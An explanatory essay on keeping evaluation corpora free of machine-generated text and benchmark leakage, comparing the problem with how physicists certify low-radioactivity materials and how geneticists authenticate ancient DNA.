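# Keeping uncontaminated reference corpora for evaluating language models

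## What reference corpora are for and how they become contaminated

A reference corpus is a collection of text that researchers keep fixed as a standard of measurement. They may use it to evaluate a language model (a program that has learned from a large body of writing to predict and produce text, like the models behind ChatGPT) or a detector (a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text), or to measure the state of a human language. Linguists built such collections long before language models could write. The Brown Corpus of English samples many kinds of writing, and many later corpora followed its design.

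People who use a corpus for measurement need to be sure that humans wrote the text and, for some purposes, that the model under test was not trained on it. Both have become harder to ensure since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the usual way of ensuring one tends to make the other less certain.

### Uses

The makers and users of a detector want to know how often it wrongly flags human writing, which they can only measure on text that certainly has a human author. Most use writing from before ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts from before 2022, fifty each of research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector flagged any of them, though a true error rate of about 1.5% could still produce that result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) applies the same test to academic documents. *AI-written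 admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) treats application essays from 2022 as human because the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. Every flag on text this old counts as an error because hardly anyone could have used a model to write it. This reasoning fails for later text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran detectors on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and calls the results "flag rates, not confirmed false positives", since nobody knew which scientists had used AI.

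Linguists who study how models write need human text to compare with the models' output. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) started from BE21, a British corpus of 500 texts in the Brown family. They gave models the first 500 words of each text to continue and kept the remaining human text, about 1,500 words, for comparison. They chose BE21 partly because its age makes it "likely purely human-authored". The studies that *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) surveys rely on comparisons like this. If the human corpus contained generated text, human and model writing would look more alike than they are.

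Political scientists and conservation biologists also use corpora to learn what people care about, by tracking changes in word frequency. Kane, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe this field, called culturomics, in *Generative AI*. Text that no person wrote can add noise to the word counts or, worse, create a false trend.

Corpora also supply material for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scored answers. Some benchmark builders use recent material so that models cannot have seen it in training. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect newly released questions and programming problems, and AntiLeak-Bench writes questions about new events and facts. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which describes all three, instead scores models on how well they compress newly published text, which amounts to how well they predict it. Model-generated text could subtly distort these scores, because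 models presumably predict other models' prose more easily than people's.

Finally, an auditor who suspects that a model trained on a benchmark needs a second set of items to compare it with. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares how well the model predicts the benchmark items with how well it predicts items it has certainly never seen, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried this and two other methods across 25 models, and the methods gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 tests. At the size of an ordinary benchmark, only LLM Dataset Inference worked, and only when the comparison set was unseen and closely matched the benchmark in style. If the match is poor, the difference in style can produce a gap that looks like a sign of training.

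### Generated text and benchmark leakage

Generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Robyn Speer, who maintained a widely used list of word frequencies, reports that ChatGPT used "delve" so much more than people do that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. A corpus full of generated text gives the wrong count for "delve" to everyone who consults it, whatever their purpose.

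Benchmark leakage occurs when information about test items or their answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to students seeing the problems and solutions before an exam. Leakage is specific to each model, so the same benchmark can leak more to one model than to another. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models after the first, largest stage of training) a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let them continue writing past the answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the test with its reference solutions, in one case including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% and Hy3-preview-Base 7%. The low figures are lower bounds on leakage,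 because the count includes only complete, near-verbatim recitation and a model can benefit from an item it cannot recite.

Test items get into training data through scraped benchmark files, blog posts, solution write-ups, and the question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026). Some developers include them on purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes leakage as likely even when developers act in good faith.

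A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Milička and colleagues list a cutoff of September 2021 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus. A newspaper article from January 2022 is therefore new to that version of GPT-4 but may be in Claude 3 Opus's training data. Developers do not always publish the cutoff, and for GPT-4.5 the list has only outsiders' estimates.

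A held-out set consists of test items that the evaluator withholds from model developers and the public. Suppose a teacher writes 120 questions, hands out 100 for practice and keeps the other 20 secret. If the class scores 95% on the practice questions and 70% on the secret ones, and the two sets are equally hard, the 70% is the better measure of what the class can do. *Measuring what Matters* advises benchmark makers to keep a held-out set. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that for some tests the whole test set stays private and developers submit their models to a server for scoring.

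### Why clean on one count often means dirty on the other

An older corpus is less likely to contain generated text but more likely to have leaked into training data. The texts in BE21, for example, are old enough to be human-written, but also old enough to have been available when developers trained most of the models in the comparison. A model trained on one of those texts might reproduce the original continuation from memory, when the experimenters wanted it to write a new one.

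Recent public text cannot have been in the training data of a model with an earlier cutoff, but it may be machine-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure includes old pages, so the share among new pages must be higher. Public text also doesn't stay unseen for long. People quickly copy a new benchmark into repositories, forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and the next round of training can include those copies.

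| Kind of text | Example | Free of generated text? | Unseen by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and public | A news article from 2015 | Almost surely | Probably not |
| Old and never digitised | Letters in an archive box | Almost surely | Yes, until someone scans and posts them |
| New and public | This month's blog posts | Uncertain | Yes, for models with an earlier training cutoff |
| New, written under observation, then sealed | Essays from a supervised room, kept offline | Yes, if the supervision worked | Yes, while the seal holds |

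Only undigitised old text and supervised, sealed new text are clean on both counts, and both cost far more than downloading a web crawl. Undigitised text is limited to what people wrote about in the past, while supervised writing can be about anything but requires someone to recruit and watch the writers. For a sense of scale, AITDNA, a small collection that Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors, contains 353 English essays and scientific texts from recruited authors. Of these, 95 were written without AI and 258 with a model, and the collection records how much of each text the model produced.

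### The end of wordfreq

Speer's word list, wordfreq, shows what happens to a reference corpus that has to stay current. It is a Python library that returns word frequencies in more than 40 languages. Programmers used it to tell common words from informative ones. ConceptNet's *wordfreq* gives the example of a product review, where "defective" carries far more information than "use". The counts came from eight kinds of source, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web text, Twitter and Reddit. Speer's *wordfreq* explains that the software combined them by dropping the highest and lowest figures for each word and averaging the rest. This method guards against one odd source but helps little when several sources share the same distortion.

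In 2024 Speer announced that the data would stop at 2021. The web crawl behind one of the eight sources had filled with generated text, and she doubted that anybody could say with confidence how people had used words after 2021. The crawl had always contained spam, but Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* (2024) quotes her as calling it "manageable and often identifiable", whereas a language model's output passes for real language.

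Generated text was only one of her reasons. Twitter, by then renamed X, no longer offered its raw data, and Reddit had begun to sell its archives at a price she thought only OpenAI would pay. Even a perfect detector of generated text would not have restored her access to either. The loss mattered because the book counts dated from 2012, much of the news from 2014 and many of the subtitles from 2018, so the list depended mainly on Wikipedia, the web, Twitter and Reddit for evidence of how usage was changing. She also wanted nothing more to do with a field that generative AI had taken over.

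Filtering out the tell-tale words probably wouldn't have helped her for long. A later revision of *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) measured how successive GPT models change word frequencies when they revise scientific abstracts, and found that GPT-5 uses "delve" less than the human authors did, at odds of about 0.7 to 1. A correction tuned to the ChatGPT of 2024 would therefore shift the count in the wrong direction for text from GPT-5. Asking a model for the frequencies looked no better. In *Integrating AI / LLMs into English-Corpora.org*, Davies compared predictions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, with real corpora and found that they did a poor job of producing the data.

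The frozen list is still useful. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical acceptability. It covers 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each type at each of three levels of word rarity, which it measures using wordfreq. A snapshot from 2021 is good enough for that purpose, but it can't show which words people have taken up since.

### Reading a detector's numbers

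Suppose an editor has 1,000 essays, 100 of them generated. The prevalence, the true share of contaminated cases, is 10%. Her detector flags 90 of the 100 generated essays, so its sensitivity, the share of contaminated cases it catches, is 90%. It also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so its false positive rate, the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, is 1%. She discards the 99 flagged essays and keeps 901, of which 10 are generated. Those 10, about 1.1% of what she kept, are the residual contamination.

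The same detector is wrong about a much larger share of the essays it flags when fewer of the essays are generated. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are generated, it catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 human ones, so roughly half of its flags are false.

An editor who does not know the prevalence can work back to it:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

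In the first pile the detector flagged 9.9% of the essays, and (9.9 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) gives the correct share, 10%. But this calculation needs an accurate false positive rate, which has to be measured on clean text of the same kind as the text being tested. Visokay and colleagues set an open detector to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark collection, then ran it on web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had captured before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To check whether these flags were errors, they ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on a sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

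If an editor ran that detector over clean English web pages, it would flag 4.5% of them. An editor who trusted the 1% false positive rate and used a sensitivity of 90% would then calculate a prevalence of nearly 4%, when the true figure is zero.

### Four responses

Evaluators have four main ways of keeping a corpus or a test clean. Detection means scoring each text and discarding any that looks machine-generated. Auditing means examining a model for signs that it has already seen the test items. Dating means admitting only text with proof that it existed before language models could have written it, a practice that Kane and colleagues compare to particle physicists' use of pre-war steel. Sealing means keeping test items away from developers and the public so that no model can train on them.

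## How physicists obtain and certify materials with low radioactivity

### Pre-war steel

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and some of what the air carries ends up in the metal. After the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air carried radioactive particles such as cobalt-60. Some steelmakers also put cobalt-60 in the walls of their vessels to monitor wear. The traces were harmless in ordinary uses of steel, but they interfered with instruments that measure very faint radiation, such as the whole-body counters that check nuclear workers for radioactive material inside them. Builders of these instruments therefore looked for steel made before 1945. Old warships were a large source, and salvagers took some steel from the German fleet, whose crews had sunk about fifty ships at Scapa Flow in Scotland after the First World War.

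Most users no longer need steel made before the weapons tests, because new steel is now clean enough for all but the most sensitive instruments. Radiation from the tests peaked in 1963, when it added 0.11 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) to the 2.4 that people receive from natural sources each year. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that year to stop testing in the atmosphere, and by 2008 the added dose had fallen to 0.005 millisieverts. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so about 1/4,000 of the cobalt-60 from 1963 remains today.

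Steel recovered because countries stopped releasing the contaminant and what they had already released decayed. Generated text, by contrast, is still spreading, and a page that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 will still be machine-written in 2123. Older signs of machine writing do become less useful over time. For example, GPT-5 no longer overuses "delve".

### Ancient lead

Some physicists search for events so rare that tonnes of material might produce a few a year, or none. They work deep underground to escape cosmic rays and often surround their detectors with lead, which blocks radiation well. But freshly smelted lead is radioactive because its ore contains uranium, which decays step by step into the radioactive isotope lead-210. Smelting removes the uranium, but chemical purification cannot separate lead-210 from the rest of the lead.

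The only remedy is to wait. Consonni, Clemenza and colleagues (2026), in *A rapid low-background assay of 210Pb in archaeological lead*, give the half-life of lead-210 as 22.3 years, so

share remaining = (1/2)^(years since smelting ÷ 22.3)

After 200 years, or about nine half-lives, 0.2% of the lead-210 remains, and after 2,000 years, or about ninety half-lives, one part in 10^27 remains. According to *CUORE-0 detector* (2016), one batch of modern lead measured 150 becquerels (decays per second) per kilogram, which implies about 150 billion atoms of lead-210 in each kilogram. After 200 years, a kilogram would still produce a decay about every three seconds. After 2,000 years, almost certainly none of the original lead-210 atoms would be left.

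CUORE, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, looks for a hypothetical form of radioactive decay. Its proposal, *CUORE*, specifies ordinary commercial lead on the outside and Roman lead, at less than 4 millibecquerels (thousandths of a becquerel) per kilogram, next to the detector. The modern batch above would need about 340 years to decay to that level. *The CUORE cryostat* (2018) describes the finished Roman shield, which weighs about five tonnes and is 6 cm thick. Its lead came from first-century BC ingots found in a shipwreck near Sardinia.

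Selecting by age works for text too, and archivists who collect web pages from before 2022 rely on it. But text doesn't get steadily purer with age as lead does. An article from 1950 is hardly more certain to have been written by a human than one from 2015, so an editor gains little by selecting text from further back than the arrival of capable models.

Physicists still measure ancient lead before they use it. Among the results that Consonni and colleagues list, one group counted 22 kg of lead for 37 days with a germanium detector and could only show that lead-210 was below 1,300 millibecquerels per kilogram. Another group built a 10-gram piece of ancient lead into a detector kept at very low temperature, and in 12.5 days showed that lead-210 was below 0.7 millibecquerels per kilogram. The first lead may have been as clean as the second, because an upper limit depends on the smallest amount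 the method can detect. Similarly, a detector that makes no false flags in a small test may still make some in a larger one.

Old lead can also pick up new lead-210, because radon, a radioactive gas in air, decays into it. Consonni and colleagues point out that refining can then spread and concentrate the contamination. CUORE's builders cast their ingots in nitrogen instead of air. An old book could be contaminated in a similar way if an editor used a language model to correct scanning errors. The book would still have its old date, but the model might have rewritten some sentences.

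### Underground argon

DarkSide-50, also under Gran Sasso, used liquid argon to look for dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Argon from the air has about one becquerel per kilogram of radioactivity from argon-39, which cosmic rays keep producing. Argon-39 has a half-life of about 300 years, so storing the argon for a few decades would reduce its radioactivity only slightly. The DarkSide physicists instead obtained about 150 kg of argon from gas wells in Colorado, where rock had shielded it from cosmic rays.

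Physicists filled the DarkSide-50 detector with low-radioactivity argon in April 2015. According to *Status and Results from DarkSide-50* (2015), the rate of recorded events fell from 50 a second to 1.6, and a first estimate put the reduction in argon-39 at a factor of 300. A closer analysis of the energies showed that some of the remaining decays came from unexpected krypton-85. After separating out the krypton decays, Agnes, Agostino and colleagues (2015), in *Results from the first use of low radioactivity argon*, measured 0.73 millibecquerels of argon-39 per kilogram, a reduction by a factor of 1,400, give or take 200.

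One good batch of gas doesn't certify the well it came from, because local rock conditions can change the gas. *DarkSide-20k* (2017), the design for a much larger successor, therefore requires a separate test of every batch.

The leftover argon later served as a blank. In 2024, to measure argon-39 in ordinary air precisely, a team at the Canfranc laboratory in Spain filled a small detector with atmospheric argon, then with the DarkSide argon. The second run measured the background from the detector and its surroundings. *Measurement of the 39Ar specific activity in atmospheric argon with DArT* (Agnes, Back and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.955 becquerels per kilogram, the most precise value so far. The team also checked whether the blank had picked up air in storage and transport after DarkSide-50 shut down. They calculated that 1% air in the gas would shift the result by about 0.01%, and their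 tests for nitrogen and oxygen showed at most a tenth of that much air.

### A background budget

LUX-ZEPLIN, or LZ, looks for dark matter with seven tonnes of liquid xenon, about 1.5 km underground in South Dakota. A dark matter particle should occasionally hit a xenon nucleus and produce a small signal. Radioactivity in the detector's own parts also produces signals, and the builders can't eliminate all of it, so they draw up a background budget that lists every known source of false events and how many to expect from each. *The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) radioactivity and cleanliness control programs* (Akerib, Akerlof and colleagues, 2020) describes the six years of measurements, or assays, used to prepare this budget.

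The collaboration began by testing its instruments. One laboratory sealed a well-studied rock sample in a beaker, and the other groups measured it without knowing its uranium, thorium and potassium content. One person who knew the answers compared the results. Several groups found and corrected mistakes, mostly in how they had simulated their detectors. Assays then still varied by about 10%, and by more for two detectors that the collaboration used mainly for preliminary screening.

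LZ has 494 light sensors next to the xenon, and it set a limit per sensor for each radioactive contaminant. The physicists assayed the raw materials, predicted what a finished sensor would contain, and then assayed 229 finished sensors to check the prediction.

| Contaminant | Limit | Predicted from raw materials | Average in finished sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 (later decay products) | 3.0 | below 0.6 | 0.9 |
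| Thorium-232 (later decay products) | 3.0 | below 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Potassium-40 | 30 | below 2.9 | 12.2 |
| Cobalt-60 | 2.5 | below 0.5 | 1.3 |

*Millibecquerels per sensor, from Akerib and colleagues. The uranium and thorium averages leave out runs that found only an upper limit, so they probably err on the high side.*

The sensors passed, but they contained at least four times as much potassium-40 as expected from the raw materials. The manufacturer evaporates potassium onto the inside of each sensor's window, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Cobalt-60 varied between batches, and 41 of the sensors came from groups that averaged 3.0 or more, above the limit. A radioactivity budget can allow for this because the experiment depends on the total. The physicists entered the average potassium figure in the budget for sensors that nobody had assayed.

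Assembly also added radioactivity. The working heads of one xenon compressor each gave off less than 1 millibecquerel of radon, but the assembled machine gave off about 17. Replacing most of the welded pipes and cleaning the gas bottles with acid reduced this to 1.5. In another case, a test weld for the titanium vessel that holds the xenon contained roughly 100 times as much thorium as the original metal. LZ stopped production and ran 91 assays over two months. The manufacturer had mistakenly used a few welding electrodes containing thorium.

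To measure dust, the team left small plates of the same materials beside the detector during assembly and examined them under a microscope. They also lifted dust from the detector with adhesive tape, because a plate never has exactly the same history as the part it represents. They estimated 0.64 grams of dust on the whole inner detector, less than half the LZ limit. For radon, they measured the empty test chambers and subtracted the radon that the chambers gave off.

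All these results went into a database that linked each assay to a component, and simulations turned the radioactivity into expected counts. *Projected WIMP sensitivity of the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) dark matter experiment* (2018) gives an expected background of 1,131 hits on electrons and 1.03 on nuclei over 1,000 days in the inner 5.6 tonnes of xenon. Dark matter should hit nuclei, and the two kinds of hit produce different proportions of light and charge, so analysts can filter out 99.5% of the electron hits, though they also lose half of the nuclear ones. That leaves 5.66 electron hits and 0.52 nuclear hits, or about six false events in 1,000 days.

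The running detector then provided a check on the projected radon level of 2 microbecquerels (millionths of a becquerel) per kilogram of xenon, which accounted for about two-thirds of the expected electron hits. *Dual-phase xenon time projection chambers for rare-event searches* (2023) reports that the first run measured 3.3 microbecquerels per kilogram, 65% more than projected. The data still fitted background alone. For a later, longer run, *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports a way to identify many of the decays that come from radon, but also a new background from a rare decay of xenon itself.

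The interpretation of a single event can depend on how much people trust the budget. In September, LZ (2026) reported one apparent hit on a nucleus at an energy where it expected very little background. Known backgrounds would produce something this unusual in about one in 200 such searches, after accounting for the number of places the analysts looked. An overlooked contaminant could make the event much less surprising.

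A corpus builder could add up the residual contamination from each source in the same way. Based on the LZ assays, it seems worth testing the finished corpus as well as the sources, since steps such as cleaning and merging can add generated text that was in none of the sources.

### Salting

Even with a radioactivity budget, physicists who can see a suspicious event may adjust their filters to remove or keep it, depending on the result they want. One safeguard is salting, in which someone secretly adds fake signals to the data and reveals them only when the analysis is final. Until then, the analysts can look at all the data, but they don't know whether a promising event is fake.

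LZ's predecessor, LUX, made about 100 fake events this way. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains that the team set aside real calibration data hidden from the analysts, stitched pulses from it together to imitate hits on nuclei, and inserted these fake events into the experiment's data. One person guarded the list of fake events. In another dark matter search, CDMSlite, the team replaced real events with fake ones, because adding events would have disrupted the numbering. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that the team replaced 393 events, a number the analysts learned only at the end.

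The amount of salt matters too. According to Cottle (2025), the LZ team capped the salt rate in its 2024 search using the limit from its first run, so that the salt could not look like a signal the experiment had already ruled out. For the next dataset, Uson (2026) gives a 97% chance of between zero and four fake events. Because there might have been no fake events, an analyst could not safely dismiss even one good candidate as salt.

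A custodian could salt a corpus by planting 200 generated documents among 10,000 collected ones and keeping the list secret while the editors do their usual cleaning. If the editors remove 180 of the 200, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a plausible range of about 85% to 93%. The custodian then deletes the other 20, which would otherwise contaminate the corpus. Planting documents certainly written by humans would also show how often the editors remove good text. Salting tests the whole cleaning procedure, including any human judgement, whereas a benchmark would test only the detector.

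The result is reliable only if the fakes are realistic. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) identifies this as the main drawback of salting, because believable fakes are difficult to make. Physicists can build theirs from recorded pulses and a theory of what dark matter would do, but a corpus custodian has to guess which models people used, what they asked for and how much they edited the answers. If the planted documents are unedited ChatGPT essays and the real contamination is human drafts polished by a newer model, the 90% figure will be too optimistic.

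### Measurement without a history

A physicist can measure how much lead-210 an unlabelled lump of lead contains without relying on anyone's records, because the atoms decay in the same way regardless of who smelted the metal. LZ also discovered by measurement that its radon estimate was too low.

Authorship leaves no physical signal comparable to radioactivity. A person and a model can write identical sentences, so the characters alone can't show which of them wrote a given one. A detector has to judge from patterns in the wording, which change as models change. Measuring its error rates also requires texts whose authorship is already known, usually from a date, a supervised writing session or the writer's word. An editor can therefore use a detector to supplement provenance records, but not to replace them.

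In 2015, physicists did not know whether the krypton in DarkSide's argon had leaked in from the air or formed underground through natural fission. Years later, Agnes, Back and colleagues analyzed the stored gas with a mass spectrometer and found the stable isotopes of krypton in the same proportions as in air. They concluded that air had probably got in during extraction in 2014. An editor who finds suspicious essays in a collection from 2024 has no comparable test if nobody kept the drafts or knows who wrote them.

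## How ancient-DNA laboratories tell old DNA from new

The corpus builder's problem is more like that of geneticists who study old human bones than that of the physicists. Lead-210 is a different isotope from the lead around it, but the DNA of a Stone Age hunter is the same substance as that of the archaeologist who dug up his skeleton, with the same four chemical letters (A, C, G and T) in almost the same order.

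### Few old molecules, many new ones

When an animal dies, its own enzymes cut up its DNA, and microbes consume much of the rest. Water and oxygen slowly break what remains into short pieces. As Poinar (2003) explains in *The top 10 list*, the DNA's survival depends more on the site's temperature than on the specimen's age.

To read so little DNA, geneticists in the 1990s used the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which copies a chosen stretch repeatedly until there is enough to read. PCR copies modern DNA at least as readily as old DNA. Gilbert and Willerslev (2006) point out in *Authenticity in Ancient DNA Studies* that ten stray copies hardly matter in an extract from fresh tissue, which contains thousands of genuine ones, but make up half the DNA in an extract from a bone with ten surviving copies. Most early studies read mitochondrial DNA, a small separate genome that people inherit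 from their mothers, because a cell holds 1,000 to 10,000 copies of it. But a modern skin cell holds just as many, so a thousandth of its mitochondrial DNA is enough to match the old DNA if PCR starts from a single old copy.

Bones also soak up DNA. Fresh bone is about 8% air by volume and degraded bone can be over 40%, so washing a bone carries the washer's DNA deep inside, where bleach, sanding and ultraviolet light don't reach. *Ancient DNA Comes of Age* (Nicholls, 2005) quotes the geneticist Tom Gilbert on archaeologists who lick bones to judge how porous they are. According to *Re-inventing ancient human DNA* (Knapp, Lalueza-Fox and Hofreiter, 2015), the first published sequence of ancient human DNA, from a 2,400-year-old Egyptian mummy, turned out to be modern contamination.

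### The 1994 dinosaur

In November 1994 Scott Woodward's team at Brigham Young University reported DNA from two bone fragments that had lain in a Utah coal mine for about 80 million years, eighty times as long as Gilbert and Willerslev expect DNA to last even in permafrost. Time's *Dino DNA* reported that Woodward was 90% sure the bones came from a dinosaur. The sequence belonged to a mitochondrial gene and differed by about 30% from the sequence of every living thing in the databases, including birds, the dinosaurs' closest living relatives. Woodward told BioWorld that this didn't worry him much, because the gene changes too fast to place such an old animal on the family tree.

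Svante Pääbo's team in Munich reanalysed the sequence and found it almost identical to a little-known fragment of human DNA. The fragment was a copy of a piece of mitochondrial DNA that had entered the chromosomes during evolution and then mutated separately. It no longer matched human mitochondrial DNA, so a database search at the time would not have revealed its source. The Independent reported that Woodward had seen the evidence and still believed the DNA came from a dinosaur. The geneticist Alan Cooper told Nicholls that a proper family tree with any mammal in it would have exposed the mistake, because the sequence would have grouped with the mammals.

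The databases did not yet contain the contaminant, and Woodward's team took its absence as a sign of great age. An editor could make the same mistake with an essay that resembles no known model's writing but came from a model the detector's makers had never sampled.

### The Cooper and Poinar criteria

Cooper and Hendrik Poinar responded to a decade of such claims with a short list of requirements in "Ancient DNA: Do It Right or Not at All" (2000). Poinar's later article gives reasons for most of them.

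| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Isolated work area | PCR makes vast numbers of copies, which drift through a building and get into new samples |
| Blanks | Any DNA in a tube that holds all the chemicals but no bone must come from the laboratory |
| Appropriate molecular behaviour | Old DNA survives in short pieces, so long stretches that copy easily are probably modern |
| Repetition in the same laboratory | A stray molecule in one tube is unlikely to turn up again in a second extract |
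| Cloning of PCR products | Separating the copies and reading several of them reveals mixtures and damage |
| Replication in an independent laboratory | Two buildings are unlikely to have the same contaminant |
| Biochemical preservation | If the proteins in a bone have decayed badly, its DNA has probably gone too |
| Count of starting molecules | With fewer than about 1,000, stray contamination is hard to exclude |
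| Animal bones from the same site | They show whether DNA can survive there, and any human DNA in them is contamination |

Poinar's article adds a tenth requirement, that the sequence should make sense on a family tree, which the dinosaur's did not.

Geneticists later relaxed several of these rules. Winters, Barta and colleagues (2011), in *To Clone or Not To Clone*, tested the cloning rule on five northern fur seals about 3,500 years old. They read each PCR product directly and then read 150 clones, which showed damage at 31 of 139 positions. Whenever the clones had a majority sequence, it matched the direct reading. One batch from one seal had no majority, and its direct reading was visibly ambiguous too. That seal's extract had only 35 copies of the target per microlitre, yet its other two batches gave a consistent sequence, which counts against a strict 1,000-molecule rule. Winters and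 colleagues add that other researchers had already discounted the protein test. According to a commentary by Cooper, Drummond and Willerslev (2004), also called *Ancient DNA*, the first Neanderthal to yield DNA would have failed it. Newer sequencing machines, which read millions of single molecules, have since made cloning unnecessary for most purposes, but clean rooms and blanks remain standard.

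A more serious weakness is that most of the requirements concern the laboratory, and much contamination happens before a bone gets there. If an excavator's DNA has soaked into a tooth, a second laboratory will find it too. Cooper and colleagues scored two studies of early modern humans in Europe against the nine requirements. The first met all nine, but its sequences were identical to those of people alive today, so nobody could tell whether they came from the fossils or from someone who had handled them. The second skipped independent replication and the count of starting molecules, but its team looked only for Neanderthal sequences in the human fossils, so a modern contaminant could not produce a false positive. This design protected the second study better than meeting the two extra requirements protected the first, though Cooper and colleagues still wanted another laboratory to repeat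 the work.

Gilbert argued from cases like this that referees were ticking boxes when they should have been thinking about each specimen. Cooper replied that judging case by case "basically equates to no standards" and would return the field to the 1990s. Gilbert seems right that meeting every item on the list doesn't prove DNA is old, but Cooper also seems right that people would be less careful without a list. The argument became somewhat less urgent when geneticists learned to look for contamination in the sequences themselves.

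A corpus builder can adopt the blank almost unchanged, using a set of documents that people certainly wrote. The set should go through the whole pipeline, including scanning, spelling correction, cleaning and merging. If the output contains sentences that nobody wrote, the pipeline added them. The old web pages that Visokay and colleagues used to check detectors are blanks for that step alone.

Blanks can miss contamination in both fields. Poinar suggests running twenty empty PCR tubes from time to time, but even if all twenty are clean, the true contamination rate could be as high as 14%. He also warns of carrier effects, in which a trace of contaminant may fail to copy in an empty tube but copy well in one that contains other DNA. Likewise, a correction program may leave clean modern essays unchanged but rewrite whole sentences in a badly scanned newspaper, so the blanks should be as messy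 as the real documents. Blanks also can't detect generated text that was already in the sources.

### How damage marks old DNA

C (cytosine) is the most useful of the four letters for recognising old DNA. Over time, water removes the amino group from some cytosines, turning them into uracil, which enzymes copy as if it were T. If a fragment originally began CAGGT and its first letter has decayed, the machine reads TAGGT. Software then lines the fragment up with a reference genome, finds C at that position, and records a C-to-T mismatch. If the decay happened on the opposite strand, the mismatch appears as G-to-A.

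These changes cluster at the ends of fragments. When an old DNA molecule breaks, one strand often sticks out beyond the other, and its exposed cytosines decay much faster than those protected by a second strand. A single mismatch could be a reading error or a real genetic difference, but thousands that become steadily more common towards the ends are hard to explain except by age. Knapp and colleagues report that the frequency of these changes rises with the age of the sample and can pass 50% in very old ones, though temperature and burial conditions affect it so much that it gives only a rough idea of age.

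The program mapDamage measures how often these mismatches occur at each distance from the ends, across a whole library (the set of fragments that a laboratory prepares from one sample). *A refined proposal for the origin of dogs* (2021) used it on remains from Gnirshöhle, a cave in Germany, and the low mismatch rates of two specimens pointed to possible contamination. A high rate shows that a library contains old DNA but doesn't rule out contamination, because a library that is half modern still has about half the mismatch rate of one that is entirely old. PMDtools scores each fragment by comparing how well old age and recent origin explain its mismatches. *Ancient DNA from mastics* (2019) used it on pitch that people chewed in Mesolithic Scandinavia. The paper discarded every fragment that scored below zero, then estimated the contamination again.

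Selecting fragments by damage discards much of the genuine old DNA. *AuthentiCT* (2020), which presents a newer program of that name, reports that a simple filter for damaged ends keeps about 30% of the old fragments and 0.4% of the modern ones. PMDtools and AuthentiCT keep about half of the old ones. In a library of 1,000 old fragments and 9,000 modern ones, the simple filter would keep 300 old and 36 modern, reducing contamination from 90% to about 11% but losing 700 genuine fragments. For some specimens, however, no other method works. Knapp and colleagues describe how geneticists used damaged fragments to reconstruct the mitochondrial genome of a 400,000-year-old human relative from Sima de los Huesos in Spain. *Selective enrichment of damaged DNA molecules for ancient genome sequencing* (2014) introduced a way to pick out the molecules that contain uracil before sequencing them.

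All these methods assume that the contaminating DNA is undamaged. In one tooth from Denisova Cave in Siberia, the contaminant had probably decayed too, and AuthentiCT underestimated the contamination.

### Estimating the contaminated fraction

The simplest estimate of contamination uses positions where the specimen's DNA and that of possible contaminants have different letters. The mitochondrial DNA of a Neanderthal from El Sidrón in Spain differs from that of 99% of living people at 130 positions. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* (2012) classified each fragment that covered one of these positions as Neanderthal or modern. If 20 of 1,000 such fragments were modern, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

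A medieval farmer's DNA has few or no such positions. For remains of our own species, a program called contamMix compares each fragment with the specimen's most common sequence and with a panel of other people's sequences, then finds the mixture that best fits all the fragments. *DNA signatures preserved in the official 1978 sample collection* (2026) applies it, with a panel of 311 mitochondrial genomes, to samples from the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that many people have touched. If most of the DNA comes from one contaminant, the most common sequence is the contaminant's, and the contamination estimate will be far too low.

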